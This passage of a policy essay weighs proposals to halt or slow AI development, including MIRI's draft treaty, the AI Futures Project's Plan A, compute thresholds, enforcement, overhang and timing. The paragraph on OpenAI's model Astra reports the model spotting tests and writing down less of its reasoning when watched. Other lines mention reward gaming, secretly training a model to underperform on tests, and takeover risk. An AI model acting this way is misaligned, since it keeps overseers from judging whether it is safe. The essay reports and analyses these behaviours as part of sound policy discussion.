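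The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar algorithms in permitted training runs, since these would suggest banned research.

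Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chip-making machines. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and members could eventually disrupt a project directly. Such disruption could lead to war, as could the threats of sabotage that others have proposed.

MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development before AI could do much of that work itself. It warned that governments would otherwise also have to control how people *run* existing models, which would require more invasive measures. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a halt today would probably need controls that the draft doesn't contain.

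### A plan that slows it down

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down enough for the world to prepare. The project therefore accepts Vinge's claim about the long run, but not his view that government fear would achieve nothing.

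*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which AI grows quickly in the early 2030s. Development then pauses in the mid-2030s, when models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on making them safe. The plan sets no single limit on the size of training runs. In the plan, governments track 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited sites, using verification technology that takes one to two years to develop.

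The AI Futures Project proposes making AI research public instead of banning it, so that no company or government could hide a breakthrough and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. Governments would still restrict dangerous advances in algorithms and let most progress come from adding chips, which are easier to monitor. They would also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each power keeps its newest computers where the other can destroy them, so a country that broke the agreement could lose the machines it needed to win a race.

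| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 |
| Threshold | 10^24 operations, enforced from the start | A pause once models match human geniuses |
| Inspections | All clusters above 16 H100s, with inspectors on site | Audited sites holding 98.5% of chips |
| Penalties | Export controls, sanctions, then disruption | Destruction of the violator's computers |
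| Research | Dangerous work banned | Results public, with some limits |

The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how to make compute visible but not how governments would make decisions together. MIRI's draft does explain this. America and China would form a council that could expand later, and every change would need the consent of all its members, which could easily produce deadlock.

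*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that even an alarmed American president could not simply carry out Plan A, because the data centres are private property and Congress and the courts would have a say. This objection also applies to MIRI's draft, which asks for more control than Plan A. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, which defends Plan A, a collapse of the agreement is a bigger risk than a secret project.

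### A cap that has to keep falling

A fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given capability needs a sixth as much compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. If it needs *C* operations today and the legal limit is *L*, the number of years until it fits under the limit is

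log(*C*/*L*) / log(*g*)

where *g* is the yearly improvement. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^28 operations and the limit is 10^26. The ratio is 100, so the capability becomes legal after log 100 / log 6, or about 2.6 years.

The last column of the table applies the same formula to clusters small enough to escape monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed can do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today must take 500 times fewer before they can train it in that time.

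| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10^28 capability fits under a 10^26 cap | Years until 16 H100s can train a 10^26 capability within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 1.3-fold | 18 | 24 |

MIRI used the threefold rate, which comes from an older estimate. The 1.3-fold rate illustrates what strict limits on research might achieve. A halt could last for decades at that rate but not at the higher ones, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware.

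Governments could lower the cap instead. At the sixfold rate, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three to hold capabilities steady. After ten years, a single H100 could reach the cap in little more than an hour. Under MIRI's draft, the director of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous, but both America and China would have to approve a longer-lasting change. The two rivals would have to agree, year after year, to ban training that they had previously allowed.

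Efficiency might improve more slowly during a halt. Much of the past improvement came from changes that help large models far more than small ones, so a limit on size would remove part of the gain. AI systems that do research might counter this by finding improvements much faster than people have. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### What Anthropic revealed about its models

A training limit of 10^26 operations is already too high to cover many leading models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

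Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same lesson for regulators. He said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors.

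The disclosure is also a problem for Plan A. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that publishing research is safe only if governments monitor every cluster large enough to use it. Such clusters may soon be too small to find, if they aren't already. A reply points out that Anthropic was describing only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26.

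The worry is reasonable but premature. A training run of nearly 10^26 operations still needs tens of thousands of chips for months. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, about 325 chips could produce an equally capable model by mid-2029. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would cover many models that a limit of 10^26 misses, but at that rate of improvement, an equally capable model would fit under MIRI's limit by then too.

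### Limits on something other than compute

Regulators would ideally limit what a model can do rather than how much compute is used to train it. MIRI would prefer this too, but notes that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Testing the model after training would be too late if the danger begins during training.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested limits based on *pretraining loss*, which measures a model's error in predicting text before developers train it further on tasks. Kaplan replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

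IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* cites Kaplan's data, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Such a rule might also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways.

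Kaplan recommends combining several measures, including capability tests, resident auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. These would suit companies that let auditors in, but they would be harder to use between hostile states, because a state could secretly train its model to do badly on the tests.

### How many actors have to comply

An agreement becomes more fragile as more governments or companies become able to break it. Suppose each capable actor has a 2 percent chance of defecting in any year, independently of the others. The chance that one actor complies for ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. For *n* actors, the chance that at least one defects is

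1 − 0.98^(10*n*)

This is 33 percent for two actors and 87 percent for ten. The table also gives the result if better enforcement reduces the yearly chance to 0.5 percent.

| Capable actors | Someone defects within ten years, at 2% a year | At 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
| 10 | 87% | 39% |
| 50 | More than 99.9% | 92% |

If governments discover and stop four out of five attempts to break the halt, the chance that at least one of ten actors succeeds within ten years falls from 87 to 33 percent, the same as for two actors with no enforcement.

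The 2 percent figure is only an illustration, and real defections would not be independent, since several countries might defect during the same crisis. For a given yearly chance per actor, such clustering makes it less likely that anyone defects at all, but more likely that the halt collapses completely.

The number of capable actors also depends on efficiency. Only a few large companies and states can afford to train a model that needs $1 billion worth of chips. If efficiency improves a hundredfold, thousands of organisations could afford to train the same model. Unless a halt also slows research, regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the cap on computing power and enforce it on more actors.

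### Smuggled chips and open models

Smuggling already weakens existing chip controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions it as one way Chinese developers get access to American chips.

Smuggling under American export controls is only a rough guide to smuggling under a treaty. China's government has little reason to enforce American rules meant to hold it back, but it would have good reason to enforce a treaty it wanted. Under a treaty, tracking would also start at the factory. Chips already sold would be harder to track, so under MIRI's draft, police and intelligence agencies would look for them.

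Even a small share of untracked computing power could matter. In the Plan A scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If governments tracked 98.5 percent of it, the rest would equal 3 million H100s, enough for a training run of nearly 10^28 operations in three months if one project controlled all of it. But the untracked chips would probably have many owners.

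Open-weight models pose a different problem because nobody can recall them after their release. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. MIRI accepts that governments couldn't stop people from using models that are already public, but thinks they could prevent large modifications to them.

MIRI's draft agreement limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, but 16 H100s, which would not be monitored, could do that much in about six months. A group that kept training past the limit would break the law, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice. This would matter more if publicly available models could already do useful AI research.

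### Why imperfect enforcement could still work

Cheaters with few chips would find it very hard to reach the frontier. The secret Chinese project in the Plan A scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while permitted research has about 100 million. According to *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, such a project is overwhelmingly likely to fail if the verification works.

That reasoning is weaker for a complete halt. The secret project would be far behind if others kept developing AI, but might lead if they stopped. With 500,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in three months, 1,500 times MIRI's limit. A complete halt therefore makes a large hidden cluster more valuable to its owner, so inspectors have to find more of the chips.

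Anyone who secretly broke a halt would also have less published work to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind America but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers learn from American models, techniques already tested by American companies, and leaked secrets. If the leading developers stopped, a secret project would have to make more of its own discoveries. This counts against MIRI's estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months, but it applies much less to Plan A, under which anyone could read the research.

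Enforcement can help even if it doesn't catch everyone. A company can't easily hire thousands of researchers, raise billions of dollars and sell its product while hiding from every government, so controls would probably stop most commercial development even if a determined state could evade them. How much this would reduce the risk depends on how much damage a single small project could do.

### The costs of a halt

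MIRI admits that its treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's technological lead, hurting investors and risking leaks of sensitive information. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades. If they are right, people would die because a long halt delayed those cures.

Part of this loss is avoidable. MIRI would allow people to keep using existing models and make exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology. Semafor's *View* argues that existing AI could support years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped now. But general-purpose models can do things that nobody would have built a specialised system for, and a halt would prevent the development of better ones.

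Whether enforcement would lead to mass surveillance depends on which computers governments have to watch. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that Plan A would not affect ordinary people much, because an H100 chip costs about $40,000 and phones and laptops contain nothing like it. Combining many cheaper chips is also very inefficient. This argument is convincing for now, but it would no longer hold if algorithms improved enough for home computers to train dangerous models. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor home computers and says it would be wrong to try.

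Researchers would lose more freedom than most people. Under MIRI's draft, the authorities would ban part of their work and interview them about the rest. A government could use the same powers to monitor its critics or to favour one AI company over the others. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid creating any regulatory body that is likely to be misused, and would begin by developing verification technology.

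MIRI answers that racing to superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because it could put unmatched power in the hands of one to ten people. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. It is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, since the new powers to enforce a halt would begin immediately.

The draft would also give America and China lasting power over everyone else's AI. Other countries could join the council only if both agreed. Both would also have to agree to any change, so either could keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed, unless the other left the treaty.

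## Would a slowdown change the outcome or only the date?

Governments might accept a slowdown more easily than a halt, but Noah Smith argues in a November 2026 Noahpinion post that a slowdown would only delay an intelligence explosion. He reasons that if AI can start one once it reaches some threshold of ability, developers will eventually reach that threshold. Halving the pace of progress would move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve one.

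If the threshold is *t* years away at today's pace and the pace falls to a fraction *s* of that, developers need *t*/*s* years to reach it. The table applies this to a threshold they would reach in 2032 without a slowdown.

| New pace | Slowdown starts in 2027 | Slowdown starts in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2037 | 2034 |
| A quarter | 2047 | 2038 |
| A tenth | 2077 | 2050 |

Smith is right that no slowdown in the table prevents the explosion, but the time gained looks small partly because he chose to halve the pace. Slowing to a tenth of the pace would gain 45 years, although it might be almost as hard to enforce as a halt. The time gained also shrinks quickly if governments wait.

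A limit could also stay in force after the explosion begins. In Li and colleagues' model, moving half of the AI researchers to other work would lengthen the worked example from 19 months to about 50. That would give people more time to react, but they would have to keep the limit in place when breaking it was most tempting.

Smith's argument applies only if a threshold exists, and he accepts that pacing might work if progress is steady. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models steady progress. It assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as growing compute allows, which rules out an explosion through software alone. The length of tasks AI can complete then grows in proportion to compute. If compute grew at half its current exponential rate, that length would double about every 262 days instead of every 131, which would delay every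 later milestone.

Smith also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the current rapid progress, which he expects to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. If he is right, pacing deserves to be taken more seriously, because he thinks it could help if progress is steady.

### What could change in the years gained

A later date changes the outcome only if the world is better prepared by then. Smith doubts it would be, because AI would improve so suddenly that alignment research would immediately fall behind. The superintelligent AI would then decide its own alignment.

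But it would make that decision with whatever aims it had when the explosion began, and those would depend on earlier research and training. These are the initial conditions that Vinge thought people could still set. This reply is also incomplete, because nobody knows whether a system would keep its original aims through many rounds of redesign.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent if developers reached the threshold in 2032. If every extra year of research removed a tenth of the remaining risk, a five-year delay would reduce the risk to about 12 percent. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would still be 20 percent in 2037. Smith and supporters of pacing disagree mainly about which case is closer to the truth.

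Anthropic's chief executive thinks one or two extra years of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't deceive people or act independently to any great extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour.

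Others expect to need much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI systems helping to do the safety research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A recent case at OpenAI, in which a few weeks of testing revealed a safety problem but didn't solve it, supports the more cautious view. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers reported that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

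Governments could also use a slowdown to make a halt possible, though Smith treats the two as alternatives. They would need a few years to develop technology to verify limits on AI work in data centres, and Smith's five years might be enough. Dean and Larsen propose a slowdown for this reason. They estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to agree on something more lasting.

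### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom has long argued for *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speeding up those that protect against them. This is compatible with his completion conjecture, because even if people will eventually develop every important technology, the order in which they do so matters. For example, it is safer to learn how to make vaccines quickly before anyone can design a new virus.

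Part of this strategy doesn't require slowing anything down. Fist and colleagues recommend speeding up work on defensive uses of AI, methods for verifying agreements, and technologies that help society recover from disruptions. They aren't certain that slowing AI itself would do more good than harm. A report by IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes setting danger thresholds in advance for automated AI research. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and compute to safer work or to wider use of existing AI.

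It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful, which can attract investment and speed up the race. AI that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. The strategy works best with technologies that protect people without also increasing the threat, such as better air filters or faster vaccine production.

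### What Anthropic has slowed down

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

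Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its models from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up highly restricted computing clusters. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects.

Amodei's second commitment, made as an experiment, is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. He wants a law that would require all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the wait.

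These steps are modest, and Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible, or why the company would realise in time if he were wrong.

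Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company itself decides when its security is good enough. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on October 26. Even this critic believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk.

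### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress in which better AI speeds up research. Forecasters can estimate a policy's effect by running such a model with and without the policy and comparing when AI reaches the same milestone. Because many inputs are uncertain, they repeat this with many sets of values and report the median difference.

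| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

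The first three rows come from Lifland, who stresses that the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are highly uncertain. The last row comes from Dean and Larsen. The waiting periods would have these effects only if they continued throughout the acceleration. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to models.

The first estimate is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff and AI agents can keep improving algorithms and testing them in smaller experiments, so the run will start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks.

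A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose the next model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one. If it arrives six weeks late, the delay sets the company back about 6 percent of 42 days, or two and a half days. If the next model would double the pace of research, the same delay would set the company back three weeks. Postponing a training run therefore slows research more as AI takes over more of the work. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the delay.

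A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop. Researchers always have to work with an older model, and the gap between it and the newest one widens as progress accelerates.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates a longer delay from the 14-day wait than the AI Futures Project does, but still finds it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, so six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He is deliberately generous in assuming that no progress happens during the waits. In practice the older models would keep working, which helps explain why the AI Futures Project's estimates are lower.

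These estimates measure when AI reaches a milestone, not how safe it is by then. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay could be more valuable than the estimate of two or three days suggests. But the company could have done much of that work without postponing the run, so the benefit of the delay itself is hard to measure.

### If rivals catch up

Amodei thinks the American lead over China limits how long a slowdown can last. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the one or two years he wants for safety research could exceed it.

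However, each month of American delay would shrink the lead by less than a month, because Chinese developers would have less American work to follow and would also slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument, and ChinaTalk gives an example. If copying and following American work saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold back their new models for an extra six months, the gap may hardly change. A slowdown preserves the lead best when companies delay releasing models. If they also limit research compute, ChinaTalk expects America to lose part of its lead, but probably not all.

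*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's. Suppose both countries use 64 percent of their compute for capabilities research, the share in Dean and Larsen's example of a company. If America adopted Dean and Larsen's 15 percent cap on that share and China did nothing, America would still have about twice as much compute for this research as China.

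Parrack also considers how America could lose this advantage. China might pool its compute while American companies remained separate. If four American companies shared the remaining compute equally, each would have about half as much as a single Chinese project. Export controls might also fail, or America might misjudge its lead and lose it by accident. The objection about rivals is therefore weak against a slowdown of several months but strong against one of several years, unless China slows down too.

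Lifland draws a different conclusion from the short American lead. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Companies face a similar choice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests why Anthropic won't stop alone. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60 percent chance when another company does, stopping alone would make the world less safe. But every company can believe this about itself, in which case none will stop.

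### If unused compute accumulates

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If developers can't train larger models but the supply of chips keeps growing, they can jump to much larger ones when the pause ends. AI researchers call this unused potential an *overhang*.

The current AI boom began with a compute overhang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games. Factories could quickly switch to making AI chips, and vast amounts of text already existed in digital form. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

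Suppose a rule froze the size of the largest training runs for three years while the compute available for one run grew fourfold a year. When the rule ended, developers could immediately train models with 64 (4³) times as much compute. If algorithms also kept improving sixfold a year, the effective increase in compute would be almost 14,000-fold. Companies could also use the extra chips to run many more AI researchers, so an explosion that began then would start faster, and the slowdown would have changed the outcome for the worse.

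Some proposals for pacing could add to the overhang. One of the AI Futures Project's options would have companies use all their compute to serve customers during a temporary pause. This would protect their income and let people benefit from existing models, but it would also give companies a reason to keep buying chips they could later use for research.

The problem is most serious if a rule freezes only training and then ends suddenly. A rule that also limits chip production or research would leave less unused potential, as would a limit that rises gradually. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers a gradually rising limit to a complete pause, and warns that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period may add no time to that period, or even shorten it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise thinks it would be a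 blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He prefers adjusting the speed to how well institutions are coping. An overhang would also be less dangerous if researchers had used the pause to learn how to build more capable AI safely.

### If the benefits come later

Even a delay that makes AI safer does harm, because it postpones cures. Amodei, who supports pacing, mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

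Bostrom weighs the harm of delay against the danger of superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will eventually die without some great medical advance, so even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth taking. In many of his models, the best course is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

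About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. In a simplified version of the argument, a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and a catastrophe would kill everyone. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent today, waiting five years saves lives on average only if it reduces the risk to below about 17 percent.

The best length of delay depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about ten years, which lowers the risk to around 7 percent. If it removes only a fiftieth each year, it is better not to delay at all.

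The case for speed is weaker if superintelligence would take decades to produce cures, or if existing AI could produce many of them during a slowdown. It is much weaker for anyone who also cares about future generations, because a catastrophe would prevent all of them from living, while a ten-year delay would do them comparatively little harm.

Bostrom prefers a late pause, which fits Amodei's view that safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones. But a late pause requires people to recognise the right moment and already have the means to slow down. If progress comes in large jumps, they may get very little warning.
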